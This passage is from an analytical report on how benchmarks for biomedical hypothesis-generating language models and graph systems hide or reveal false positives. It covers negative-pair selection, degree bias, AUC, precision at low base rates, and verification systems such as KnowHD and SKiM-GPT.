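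## Which tests reveal false positives, and which hide them?

A test can reveal false positives only if it includes negative pairs, and some common evaluations of hypothesis generators include none. When a test does include them, the result depends on how the researchers chose them, whether the model had already seen the answers, and how many negative pairs there were for each related pair. Changing only this ratio can lower the same model's precision from 78% on a balanced test to about 3% in a search where one pair in 100 is related.

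### Rediscovering famous links

The traditional test in literature-based discovery is to check whether a system can rediscover a well-known link. Besides fish oil and Raynaud's disease, Tyagin and Safro mention magnesium and migraine, and estrogen and Alzheimer's disease. They criticize the method because few such links exist and some are more than 30 years old. In some studies, the training data also included papers published after the discovery, so the system only had to retrieve the answer. Language models are especially prone to this problem because many later papers retell Swanson's discoveries.

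Even with clean training data, a program that answered yes to every question would rediscover every famous link. The test is more informative if the system has to rank candidates. If it ranks 5,000 diseases by how likely fish oil is to help them and Raynaud's disease comes third, it has placed all but two of the alternatives below Raynaud's.

### Rating written hypotheses

When a model writes hypotheses in prose, there is no list of pairs to mark right or wrong, so researchers often have people or another model rate the text. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators*, used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to summarize papers as background knowledge and the hypothesis that followed from it. They gave various models the background and asked for a hypothesis. GPT-4 then scored each hypothesis from 0 to 3 on novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability,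 meaning whether existing methods or data could test it.

None of the four criteria measures whether the hypothesis is true. "Fish oil worsens Raynaud's disease by thickening the blood" would have been novel, relevant, significant and easy to test in 1985, so it could have received full marks. Qi and colleagues also compared each hypothesis with the one in the paper, using scores based on shared words. Those scores hardly change if a model writes "raises" where the paper has "lowers".

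Human experts also rated some of the output. Giving GPT-3.5 five examples from related papers raised its verifiability score from 2.08 to 2.62 and lowered its novelty score from 1.54 to 1.31. Neither score measures false positives, though the trade-off might matter to a researcher.

Qi and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between the model's ratings and those of three experts, and they take this as support for using language models as evaluators. But every human score they list for a single criterion is a multiple of 1/13, which suggests a small sample of about 13 ratings per score.

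*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far weaker agreement between language models and scientists. The researchers had 26 language models write hypotheses from the puzzles described in recent preprints, and asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate them. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings, mostly in biology and medicine. Three other language models then rated the hypotheses on the same scale, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

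The judges also favored machine-written ideas. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the language models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. These judges date from 2025 and newer ones may be better, but a study that relies on such a judge needs to show that the judge can recognize a bad hypothesis.

Unlike Qi and colleagues, Bao and colleagues asked the scientists how likely each hypothesis was to be true. Their answers are closer to what a laboratory needs to know, but they are still opinions about experiments that nobody has run. The scientists also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

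Published papers supply few of the missing negatives. Bao and colleagues found that only 0.8% of papers proposed a substantive null hypothesis, meaning a prediction that an expected effect is absent. The language models proposed them even less often, and in 90.6% of the cases where a paper proposed one, no model did. A test that compares models with published hypotheses will therefore almost never include a case where the right answer is "no effect".

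### Random negative pairs are too easy

The simplest way to make negative pairs is to draw two concepts at random and check that no relation between them is on record. The concepts in these pairs tend to be less well studied than those in related pairs, which is an irrelevant difference.

Suppose one gene has 1,000 recorded relations and another has one. A researcher who picks related pairs at random from a knowledge graph is 1,000 times as likely to pick a pair with the first gene as a pair with the second. But if the researcher makes negative pairs by picking concepts at random, the two genes are equally likely to appear. The number of links a concept has is its degree. If p(k) is the share of concepts with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, then the share among the concepts in related pairs is

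$$p_{\text{related}}(k) = \frac{k \, p(k)}{\langle k \rangle}$$

so well-connected concepts are overrepresented in exact proportion to their degree.

In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could predict links from degree alone. The program scored each pair by multiplying the two degrees. They measured success with AUC, the chance that a related pair scores higher than a negative one. Across 90 networks of many kinds, the program averaged an AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th out of 26 methods, ahead of many sophisticated ones.

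They then drew the negative pairs from a list in which each concept appeared once for every link it had. This made well-connected concepts as likely to appear in the negative pairs as in the positive ones, and the program's AUC fell to 0.54, the lowest of all 26 methods. Other rankings changed too. One neural network rose from 14th place to second, so a researcher relying on the original test would have chosen the wrong system.

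Making negative pairs hard in some other respect may not remove the clue. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) compares several kinds of negative pair on the same network, though the links are between websites.

| Negative pairs | AUC of a score based only on degree |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.978 |
| Chosen to be semantically hard | 0.989 |
| Corrected for degree | 0.665 |
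| Closely matched for degree | 0.550 |

The semantically hard pairs were no harder at all for a program that only counted links.

Many biomedical tests match negative pairs by type, which can still leave differences in popularity. For each related pair, Tyagin and Safro kept one concept and replaced the other with ten concepts of the same UMLS type. If the pair was a drug and a disease, they kept the drug and substituted other diseases. This prevents a system from scoring well just by learning which types of concept go together. But the true partner might be breast cancer and the substitutes ten obscure syndromes, so a system could still do well by favoring famous diseases. Their comparison of graph systems didn't include a program that used only popularity, so we can't tell how much popularity helped.

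For a language model, the equivalent of degree is how often papers mention a concept. A model that answers yes whenever both names are familiar from its training could appear to distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. TruthHypo may have the same weakness, because Xiong and colleagues included only relations reported in more than one article, which probably favored well-studied concepts. One check would be to score the same pairs by the number of earlier papers on each concept and see how well those scores predict the answers.

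### When a false positive is true

A stricter rule accepts a negative pair only if the two concepts have never appeared together. Ding, Dahal and colleagues (2024) used this rule to train a ranking system in *Learning to Rank Complex Biomedical Hypotheses for Accelerating Scientific Discovery*. They took the subject terms that librarians had assigned to a paper, replaced one with a random term that had never appeared with the others, and trained the system to score the original set higher than the altered one.

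The rule makes obvious mistakes unlikely, but it can also label undiscovered links as negatives. Swanson was looking for concepts that papers had not yet connected, so in 1985 fish oil and Raynaud's disease might have qualified as a negative pair. A system that learned the rule perfectly would reject such discoveries. Ding and colleagues partly allow for this problem. An altered set could be more valid than some other paper's real one, so they compare each altered set only with its own original.

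Records can be missing even when annotators have the evidence in front of them. In *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs*, Brokman, Ai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1 list the relations stated in biomedical texts, then compared the lists with those of human annotators. On a set of abstracts about diseases caused by chemicals, GPT-4's precision was only 49%. But when the researchers examined the errors across their seven datasets, they found that many apparent false positives were correct relations that the annotators had missed, though they don't give a count. Other errors were real, including some claims that reversed the relation in the text.

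The task was easier to check than a relation question, since a reviewer could reread the text. For a pair that nobody has studied, only an experiment can settle the matter. It is still possible to work out how much missing records could change a result. Suppose a share m of the supposed negative pairs are really related, and the model says yes to these as often as to recorded relations. With recall r and a true false-positive rate f, the measured rate is

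$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)f + m r$$

On TruthHypo, GPT-4o has a recall of 69.6% and a measured false-positive rate of 19.7%. The true rate would be 17.1% if 5% of the negative pairs were really related, and 14.2% if 10% were. For all the false positives to be real discoveries, 28% of the negative pairs would have to be related, which is hard to believe of pairs selected for having no known link. Missing records therefore make the measured rate somewhat too high, but they can't account for most of it.

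Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking experts to judge a mix of pairs that the model accepted and rejected, without revealing which is which. Pairs that somebody has tested without finding an effect are even better, but journals publish too few of them. Large screening experiments are a more promising source because they record negative results as well as positive ones.

### Time splits and memorized answers

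A time split is meant to keep the answers out of the training data, but the relevant date is hard to determine. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, used PubMed's record numbers as a stand-in for publication dates. A result may also circulate as a preprint or conference abstract months before the paper that a benchmark counts as its first report.

Outsiders usually don't know what data commercial models were trained on. Brokman and colleagues note that all seven of their datasets are on the web, so GPT-4 and o1 may have trained on them. They take the models' very low scores on two of the datasets as a sign that this may not have happened.

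Memorization can inflate a model's precision without making it better at rejecting negative pairs. Suppose a model classifies 50% of new relations and 20% of negative pairs as related. On a balanced test, its precision is 71%. If its training data included many of the related pairs and its recall rises to 90%, its precision rises to 82%, but its false-positive rate is still 20%.

The prompt can leak the answer too. Qi and colleagues tested models on 200 hypotheses from papers published in August 2023, after the models' training data ended. But they extracted the background they gave the models from the same papers. Scientists write their introductions knowing how the study turned out, so the background may have hinted at the result. Bao and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding any background containing a sentence too similar to the paper's hypothesis. They set the cutoff using 20,000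 rephrased sentences so that the filter would also catch paraphrases.

A time split doesn't fix badly chosen negative pairs. According to *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026), earlier work found that the bias toward well-connected concepts persists when researchers test a method on a later snapshot of a network. Concepts that were popular before the cutoff usually stay popular after it.

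Researchers can look up old negative pairs in a newer edition of the database to see which have since turned out to be related. If a model had predicted a relationship for many of those pairs but few of the remaining ones, some of its apparent false positives would have been good predictions.

### How Dyport was built

Dyport, the benchmark on which Tyagin and Safro tested BioGPT, addresses several of these problems. To build it, they took recorded relations from eight curated databases, including KEGG (genes and biological pathways) and DisGeNET (genes and diseases). They translated the names into UMLS codes, discarded any concept without one, and then kept only the pairs that also appeared together in a MEDLINE abstract.

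Each pair of concepts enters the graph in the year when an abstract first mentions both, producing a graph for each year. Tyagin and Safro trained the graph systems on data from before 2016 and tested them on later pairs. The dates are approximate, because an abstract can mention two concepts years before anyone shows that they are related.

A time split can still contain many new but trivial relations, so Dyport also gives each pair an importance score, which is the average of its percentile ranks on six components. These include the number of later citations, how much the new link helps a program predict the following year's links, and how little the two concepts' neighborhoods in the graph overlap. Under the overlap component, a link between distant parts of the graph counts as less obvious.

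The graph systems tended to do worse on pairs with higher importance scores. A test dominated by minor additions to familiar topics would therefore make them look better than they are at finding the relations researchers most want. But the citation component of the importance score partly measures attention, which a relation can receive for reasons other than its value.

### One system, three very different scores

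Tyagin and Safro score systems with AUC, whose full name is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To calculate it, they compare every related pair with every negative pair and count how often the related one scores higher:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{comparisons that the related pair wins}}{\text{related pairs} \times \text{negative pairs}}$$

Suppose two related pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative pairs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The first related pair scores higher than all three negatives and the second scores higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

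One of the systems was AGATHA, which Tyagin and Safro had helped develop. It builds a graph from all MEDLINE abstracts and trains a neural network to predict missing links. They tested the version trained on data up to 2015 with three equal-sized sets of related pairs.

| Where the related pairs came from | All pairs | Two genes | Disease and gene | Two organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text-mining program | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.905 |
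| Curated databases, matched to abstracts (Dyport) | 0.715 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.922 |
| Curated databases, no matching abstract | 0.579 | 0.530 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The same system, AGATHA, had an overall score that ranged from good to slightly better than chance, depending on the test set. The first set came from SemRep, a program that extracts relations from text and was also used to build AGATHA's graph. SemRep's extractions are noisy, and the best-connected concepts in its graph are vague ones such as "Patients" and "Pharmaceutical Preparations". A system trained on that graph can do well on the first set partly by learning what SemRep tends to extract, which may have little to do with biology.

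The third set has no publication dates, so it could include relations scientists knew about before 2016. AGATHA still did worst on it. Tyagin and Safro suggest that relations missing from abstracts follow different patterns from those that text-mining systems learn. If so, researchers can't use a high score on relations found in abstracts to predict how the system would do on other kinds of relation.

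An overall score also hides large differences between subjects. On Dyport's pairs, AGATHA's AUC was 0.715 overall, but 0.922 for two organic chemicals and only 0.612 for two genes, so a geneticist who relied on the overall score would expect too much. Newer training data would not help much. On relations from 2021, a version of AGATHA trained up to 2020 scored 0.695, compared with 0.691 for the 2015 version.

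### Comparing a yes or no with a ranking

AGATHA gave each pair a score, while BioGPT output "yes" or "no". Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 allows an AUC to be calculated for a language model, but most comparisons between a related pair and a negative pair are then ties. For example, if the model outputs "yes" for both pairs, both score 1.

The usual convention is to count a tie as half a win. The AUC of a yes-or-no model with recall r and false-positive rate f is then

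$$\text{AUC} = r(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[rf + (1-r)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

where the first term counts the clear wins and the bracket counts the ties. An always-yes program gets 0.5, as it should. But under the formula that Tyagin and Safro print, a tie counts for nothing, so the same program would get 0. GPT-4o's answers on TruthHypo would give 0.75 under the first rule and 0.56 under the second. One figure is above AGATHA's 0.715 and the other is below it, although GPT-4o's answers are the same in both cases. (The two systems also faced different pairs, so the comparison would mean little under either rule.)

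Ranking the pairs by the model's probability of "yes" avoids most ties. If only the printed answers are available, a researcher can compare the two systems at the same number of yes answers. For example, if the language model outputs yes for 500 pairs, the researcher takes the graph system's top 500 from the same list and counts how many pairs in each group are related.

### What happens when true relations are rare

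AUC doesn't depend on how many negative pairs there are for each related one. Neither do recall and the false-positive rate. Precision does, and precision is what determines how many experiments a laboratory will waste. If π is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The numerator is the share of all pairs that are related and get a yes. The denominator adds the negative pairs that get one.

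Suppose a model with GPT-4o's recall and false-positive rate on TruthHypo screens 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are truly related. It would classify as related about 70 of the 100 related pairs (69.6%) and about 1,950 of the 9,900 unrelated pairs (19.7%). About 3.4% of those roughly 2,020 leads would be real. On a test with equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, the same two rates give a precision of 78%.

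| Base rate | Precision | False leads for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 78% | 0.3 |
| 31% | 61% | 0.6 |
| 9% (ten negative pairs for each related one) | 26% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 283 |

Nobody knows the base rate for an open-ended search, and it depends on what the researcher asks about. The 31% in the table is the share of drug pairs in Liang and colleagues' benchmark that have a recorded interaction. The share of all possible gene-disease pairs that have an important relation is presumably far lower. A researcher can raise the base rate by asking only about plausible pairs, but this may also raise the false-positive rate. In Mohan and Karaletsos's experiments, models accepted many more invalid mechanisms when a chain of interactions connected the drug to the disease.

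Picking pairs at random would give a precision of 1%, so the yes answers from the model in the example are still more than three times as likely to be right as a random choice. The model would be a reasonable first filter if a cheap and accurate second test were available. To reach a precision of 50% with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, 28 times lower than the one it had.

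### The top of the list

Most laboratories can't test 2,000 leads, and a list of plain yes answers doesn't help them choose. If the laboratory in the example could run only 20 experiments and picked 20 leads at random, it would find 0.7 true relations on average, with about a 50% chance of finding none.

Ding and colleagues similarly argue that most earlier hypothesis-generation systems listed as many hypotheses as possible without ranking them usefully, which wastes researchers' time on ideas that experiments won't support. When a system ranks its hypotheses, the useful measure is precision among the top k pairs, where k is the number that the laboratory can test.

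A high AUC can hide false positives at the top of a ranking. For example, a system could rank 100 unrelated pairs first, then all 100 related pairs, then the other 9,800 unrelated pairs. Each related pair would outrank about 99% of the unrelated ones, so the AUC would be 0.99, but the first 100 experiments would all fail.

In the usual benchmark, a system has to separate related from unrelated pairs in a prepared list. In practice, it often has to search the entire graph, where many unlinked pairs look as promising as the linked ones. Aiyappa and colleagues therefore had each method recommend 50 partners for every concept and checked how many were right. The methods' ranking on this task was closer to their ranking on the degree-matched test than to their ranking on the standard one. So matching negative pairs for popularity also seems to make a test a better guide to performance in a real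 search.

### The cost of checking

The average cost of finding one true relation is the cost of one experiment divided by the precision. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 per experiment, the estimate is about $6,400 using the precision from the balanced test, but about $145,000 at a base rate of 1%.

Some evidence suggests that testing hypotheses is already the step that limits research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), and the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those surveyed, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

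The survey recorded scientists' own impressions and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. It also covered many kinds of AI use, so its results don't establish that false positives caused the backlog. The backlog could be growing because scientists have more good ideas. Either way, a laboratory with a long queue gains little from another 2,000 leads unless it can tell which to test first.

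Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall explains that checking is harder in biology than in mathematics, because formal rules can settle whether a proof is correct, while a prediction about a protein requires laboratory work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

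### A specification for an adequate test

Dyport and TruthHypo each meet some of the following conditions, but neither meets them all.

1. The related pairs should date from after the end of every tested model's training data, counting preprints as well as papers. A separate set of older pairs would show how much memory helps.
2. Each related pair should have at least ten negative pairs of the same types, matched for how many papers mention each concept. The test should report results separately for negative pairs that share a middle term and for pairs that experiments have tested without finding an effect.
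3. There should be several thousand negative pairs. A model with a false-positive rate of 0.7% would make only about five errors on TruthHypo's 674, too few for a precise estimate. On 3,600 it would make about 25.
4. The question should be neutral, name the kind of relation, and allow both "no relation" and "I don't know". Asking whether the concepts are unrelated would expose a preference for one word.
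5. The researchers should record the probability of "yes" along with the printed answer, and publish the number of yes, no and unclear answers for related and negative pairs separately.
6. The same pairs should go to an always-yes program, a program that scores pairs only by popularity, and a simple graph system.
7. Experts who don't know the model's answers should review a random sample of negative pairs, half of which the model accepted.
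8. The results should include precision at several realistic base rates, and precision among the top 20 or 100 pairs, depending on how many a laboratory could test.

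## Do retrieved evidence and checking steps repair the answers?

Retrieved evidence and checking steps help most when a text already states the relation. When no text does, the measured gains are smaller, and few tests measure how many unrelated pairs the system still accepts. On TruthHypo, adding retrieved knowledge to the prompt lowered the false-positive rate for some models and raised it for others. The systems below also filter the evidence, score a hypothesis against it, or have a model criticize its own answer.

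### How good does a checking step have to be?

A checking step takes the pairs to which a model said yes and discards some of them. If it keeps a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{false leads per true lead, after} = \frac{b}{a} \times \text{false leads per true lead, before}$$

At a base rate of 1%, a model with GPT-4o's error rates on TruthHypo produces about 28 false leads for each true one. A check that kept 90% of the true leads and 10% of the false ones would reduce the 28 to about three. A check that kept 90% of both would leave the ratio unchanged and lose a tenth of the true leads. Researchers therefore need to know what share of true leads and what share of false leads a check keeps, and they can measure the second only if the test includes wrong answers.

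### Stated relations and predicted ones

Finding a relation in a text and predicting one that no text states are different tasks, and the right answer for the same pair of concepts can differ between them. *ANCHOR-RE* (Ming, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the first task, which takes a sentence and two concepts and names the relation the sentence expresses, if any. In one example, the sentence mentions research on detecting circulating DNA to identify cancers. The model answered that the DNA and cancer are associated, which counted as an error because the sentence only describes research and doesn't assert a relation. But someone asking in general whether circulating DNA is related to cancer would expect a yes.

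ANCHOR-RE builds checks from a language model's false positives. The model first labels training sentences, and the system collects those where the model marked a relation but human annotators found none. Another model turns the recurring mistakes into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the two concepts merely occur near a verb that sounds causal. For each new sentence, one model proposes a relation, using similar labeled sentences and facts from biomedical databases. A verifier then looks for a phrase in the sentence that supports the proposal. It rejects the proposal only if it finds no such phrase and at least one check applies.

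On SemRepGS, a set of expert-labeled sentences, the full system raised GPT-5's precision from 53% to 58% and lowered its recall from 84% to 82%. The verifier itself made a small improvement. Scores with and without it imply that it removed about 17% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, so b/a was about 0.87.

The gain looks larger on a set of sentences about drug interactions, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77% to 88%. However, about 83% of the pairs in that set have no relation, so a program that always answered "no relation" would score higher than GPT-5 did without help.

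Database facts barely improved the answers on either set. For SemRepGS, the database contained a direct relation for only 7% of the pairs, and it would contain none for a new hypothesis.

Ming and colleagues also ran the system on 100 articles from 2026, which the model could not have seen in training. One of the researchers checked 500 of the reported relations and judged 69% correct, so about three in ten were wrong even though the model was given the source sentence. The verifier would be less able to check a new hypothesis, because there would be no source sentence to quote and its checks look for misread sentences.

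### Scoring a hypothesis against abstracts

SKiM-GPT, built by Freeman and colleagues, comes closer to hypothesis generation because it starts from indirect links like Swanson's. A user might enter one disease, a list of about 19,000 human genes, a list of approved drugs and a general hypothesis, for example that the drug treats the disease through its effect on the gene. A co-occurrence search finds combinations of disease, gene and drug, and a filter discards irrelevant abstracts. A language model then scores each hypothesis from −2 to +2 and explains the score, citing the abstracts.

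To test the scores, four experts read the abstracts for 14 hypotheses and scored them on the same scale. Agreement, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The system's median score had the same direction as the experts' for all 14 hypotheses and fell within the range of their scores for 12.

Fourteen is a small sample, and all four experts were among the paper's authors. Two of them had also selected the hypotheses, aiming for a wide spread of scores, although they kept their reasons from the others until the scoring was finished. More basically, the experts and the system judged the same abstracts, so the result suggests that the system reads abstracts much as these experts do, but it can't show whether the hypotheses they favored are true.

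Kappa was also 0.84 without the relevance filter, so the filter made no difference to agreement on these examples. It should matter more when abbreviations are ambiguous. But even after fine-tuning, it let through a third of the irrelevant abstracts in its own test.

In another experiment, Freeman and colleagues tested whether the scoring model relied on the abstracts or on what it had learned in training. They asked whether each of 20 approved breast cancer drugs improves patients' outcomes. With no abstracts, the median score was +2, as expected for well-known drugs. When they supplied invented abstracts reporting that the drugs had no relationship to outcomes, the hypothesis of no relationship received a median of +2. The negative hypothesis also received +2 when the invented abstracts reported that the drugs did not work.

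The model apparently followed the invented text even when that text contradicted well-established facts. Freeman and colleagues wanted this, but it also means that errors and gaps in the literature pass into the scores. All the medians they give are for hypotheses that matched their abstracts, and all are +2, so a model that endorsed every hypothesis would have produced the same medians. A stronger test is whether the score falls when the hypothesis and the abstracts disagree. They say that the scores follow the abstracts, but their text gives no medians for such cases.

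The most direct evidence on false positives comes from a search for breast cancer drugs. Freeman and colleagues took the 20 combinations with the strongest statistical association and judged 16 of them to be real. SKiM-GPT gave positive scores to all 16 and zero or negative scores to three of the other four. It gave no score to the fourth, in which the search had confused the gene SLN with "sentinel lymph node".

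A program that accepted everything would have had a precision of 80% on this list, and SKiM-GPT had 100%. But the list had only four false leads, too few to estimate b reliably. The combinations were also among the best documented in cancer medicine, such as the drug olaparib and the gene BRCA1. The test therefore shows that the system can sort known relations from accidental ones, but not how it scores a hypothesis that nobody has tested. The sorting would still spare researchers a lot of reading, since the four experts needed more than eight hours each to read 159 abstracts and the system took about 14 minutes.

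### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

KnowHD, which Xiong and colleagues developed alongside TruthHypo, checks the reasoning that a model gives for its answer. A language model splits the hypothesis and its rationale into separate claims. For each claim, the system retrieves up to eight passages from papers published before 2023, along with any links in the knowledge graph between the concepts that the claim mentions. A language model then decides whether this material fully supports the claim. The groundedness of a hypothesis is

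$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved material supports}}{\text{all claims in the hypothesis and its rationale}}$$

With both graph links and passages, GPT-4o-mini gave the right relation for 60.96% of the chemical and gene pairs, and for 72.77% of those where its answer had groundedness above 80%. Average groundedness was 79%, so a large share of the answers probably passed the cutoff. The higher accuracy among well-grounded answers is useful evidence because the related pairs in TruthHypo were new and the checker had only older material. However, the accuracy figure combines related and negative pairs, so the false-positive rate among these answers is unknown.

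Xiong and colleagues also used groundedness to choose among five answers to the same question. With both kinds of outside knowledge in the prompt, picking the best-grounded answer gave an average accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 59.9% in their main test. When GPT-4o-mini answered without outside knowledge, picking the most common answer was slightly more accurate than picking the best-grounded one (61.9% versus 59.8%).

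Comparing the paper's settings shows a weakness in the score. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results from memory alone and with passages from the literature added.

| Pairs | Groundedness, from memory | Groundedness, with passages | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 74% | 83% | 61% | 60% |
| Disease and gene | 79% | 85% | 59% | 54% |
| Gene and gene | 76% | 84% | 53% | 51% |

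The passages made the rationales look better supported for every type of pair, but accuracy fell for every type and the model's false-positive rate rose. The rationales probably looked better supported because the model repeated facts from the passages, and the checker then found support for those facts in the same literature. Xiong and colleagues found that some well-grounded wrong answers only repeated or paraphrased material in the prompt. Groundedness may therefore help to compare answers produced in the same way, but a rise in groundedness after a change to the system doesn't mean that its answers have improved.

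The researchers also tested KnowHD on hypotheses written in prose. GPT-4o-mini wrote five hypotheses for each of a set of research backgrounds. They paired the best-grounded hypothesis with the worst-grounded for each background and kept 54 pairs with a large difference in grounding. Two experts chose the hypothesis in each pair they thought more likely to be true, and 59% of their choices went to the better-grounded one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test on 108 independent votes, two for each pair. But the experts agreed on 80% of the pairs, so their votes were not independent, and allowing for this raises the p-value to about 0.06.

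### Why support can favor familiar ideas

In 1985, KnowHD would have given Swanson's fish oil hypothesis a groundedness of 67%, which fails an 80% cutoff. The rationale makes three claims: fish oil lowers blood viscosity, patients with Raynaud's disease have unusually viscous blood, and fish oil may therefore relieve Raynaud's. The literature supported the first two claims but did not mention the third, which was Swanson's discovery. A restatement of textbook knowledge would have scored 100%.

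A longer rationale could let the hypothesis pass without strengthening the case for it. If the model added four true but irrelevant facts about fatty acids, the checker would find support for six of the seven claims, and groundedness would rise to 86%.

One could instead check only the steps that lead to the conclusion. The fish oil hypothesis would then score 100%, but so would many false hypotheses, because two well-documented links don't prove a third.

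Freeman and colleagues warn that publication bias may also skew SKiM-GPT's scores, especially when few abstracts are available. New hypotheses have the fewest abstracts. Expert reviewers may not correct the bias, since they also tend to find an idea more believable when it resembles what they have read.

A hypothesis whose steps are well documented still has a better chance of being true than one whose steps are invented, and groundedness did predict accuracy on relations that were absent from the older graph. Familiarity could explain part of that link, for example if well-studied genes have both better-supported rationales and easier questions. Researchers could test this by comparing the accuracy of well-grounded and poorly grounded answers about concepts that appear in similar numbers of papers.

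### Filtering out what is already known

Preiss (2025), in *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery*, uses a language model to filter out known ideas. A conventional A-B-C search first proposes pairs of a drug or gene and a disease. The model then answers whether there is "an already known and established" treatment relation between the two, and the system discards the pairs that get a yes. If the model tends to say yes, the system will discard too many candidates. The filter checks only whether a pair is known, so a false but original pair passes through.

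In a validation test, Preiss took 50 drug and disease pairs from clinical trials that started in May 2024 or later. Llama-3.1-8B classified 60% of them as already known, and Command R+, a larger model, classified 70% as known. Preiss examined ten of the pairs that Command R+ had classified as known. Nine concerned trials that compared a possible new treatment with existing ones, and a published link connected the two. The filter may therefore discard treatments that resemble known ones but are promising enough to test in patients.

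In another case, the model described a connection between anticonvulsants and diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, as already known, but its explanation recommended research into whether there was any connection. Adding retrieved facts to the prompt did not solve such problems. In one sample of 1,000 pairs, the number of unclear answers rose from 15 to 72, and Preiss found that most of the new ones contradicted themselves.

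Preiss also used a language model earlier, to extract relations from abstracts before the search combined them. Extracting stated relations is the easier task, and the search produced a shorter list of candidates with the model's relations than with those from SemRep, an older extraction program. For Raynaud's disease, it proposed 33 candidates with the model's relations and 99 with SemRep's, and both lists included fish oil.

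A larger search used papers from January and February 2023 and counted how many of its candidates were reported as treatments in later papers by the end of 2024.

| Source of the relations | Candidates | Reported later | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemRep | 207,123 | 0.32% | 660 |
| Language model | 124,086 | 0.45% | 560 |

The language model's list had a better success rate but contained about 100 fewer of the later findings. Both rates are probably too low, since many true relations would take longer than two years to appear in print. Even so, filtering out known pairs could raise the success rate only slightly. The model classified 19% of a sample from the shorter list as known, so removing such pairs would raise the rate from 0.45% to only about 0.56%, even if no later findings were lost. Preiss did not report how many later findings the filter removed.

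### Explaining a link with paths through the literature

After the BioGPT test, Tyagin, Safro and three colleagues built a system that gives a language model better context than a pair of definitions. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which starts from a graph that links two concepts if a MEDLINE abstract mentions both. For each pair of concepts, the system finds short paths through the graph. A trained network ranks the paths, and the language model receives abstracts from a high-ranking path.

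The network learned from past discoveries, where a path counted as good if its middle terms later appeared in the abstracts that first mentioned the two end concepts together. On pairs first linked in 2022 or later, the network scored a good path above a bad one about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for MedCPT, a standard biomedical search model. This is strong evidence that the network can find relevant middle terms for pairs that are really connected. The path scores might also help separate related pairs from negative ones, but Tyagin and colleagues did not test this.

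The language model then has to explain how the two concepts might be indirectly related. A feedback loop checks the explanation, with SemRep breaking it into simple statements, such as "drug X inhibits protein Y", and AGATHA, the graph system from the Dyport tests, checking each one. A statement passes if AGATHA's graph already contains it, or if its score falls within the top 10% of scores for comparable random pairs. If a statement fails, the system replaces the abstract that most likely led to it and prompts the model for a new explanation, up to five times.

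| Statements that AGATHA judged implausible | No retrieval | Retrieved abstracts | Abstracts and feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |

Retrieval alone did not reduce the share of implausible statements for any of the three models. The feedback loop did, but it revises each explanation until the explanation passes AGATHA's check, and AGATHA also calculates the final error rate. The improvement therefore shows that the loop works as designed, but an independent evaluation would have to confirm that the explanations became more accurate, especially since AGATHA's AUC on Dyport was only 0.715. Llama-3.3-70B did best without retrieval, perhaps because its training data included the papers that reported the links.

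All 106 pairs in this comparison were real, and the prompt implies that a relationship might exist, so a model that could explain any pair of concepts would do well. In a separate case study, experts proposed five pairs and found the system's explanations for them plausible. One explanation connected the gene GABRA5 to the epilepsy drug carbamazepine by combining an abstract about genes and suicidal behavior with a case report of a patient with seizures. The mechanism is reasonable, but a capable model could probably write something similar for many unrelated pairs of a brain gene and a brain drug. Asking the system to explain negative pairs as well, and showing experts both kinds without labels, would test whether its explanations help people tell real pairs from negative ones.

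### Models that criticize their own hypotheses

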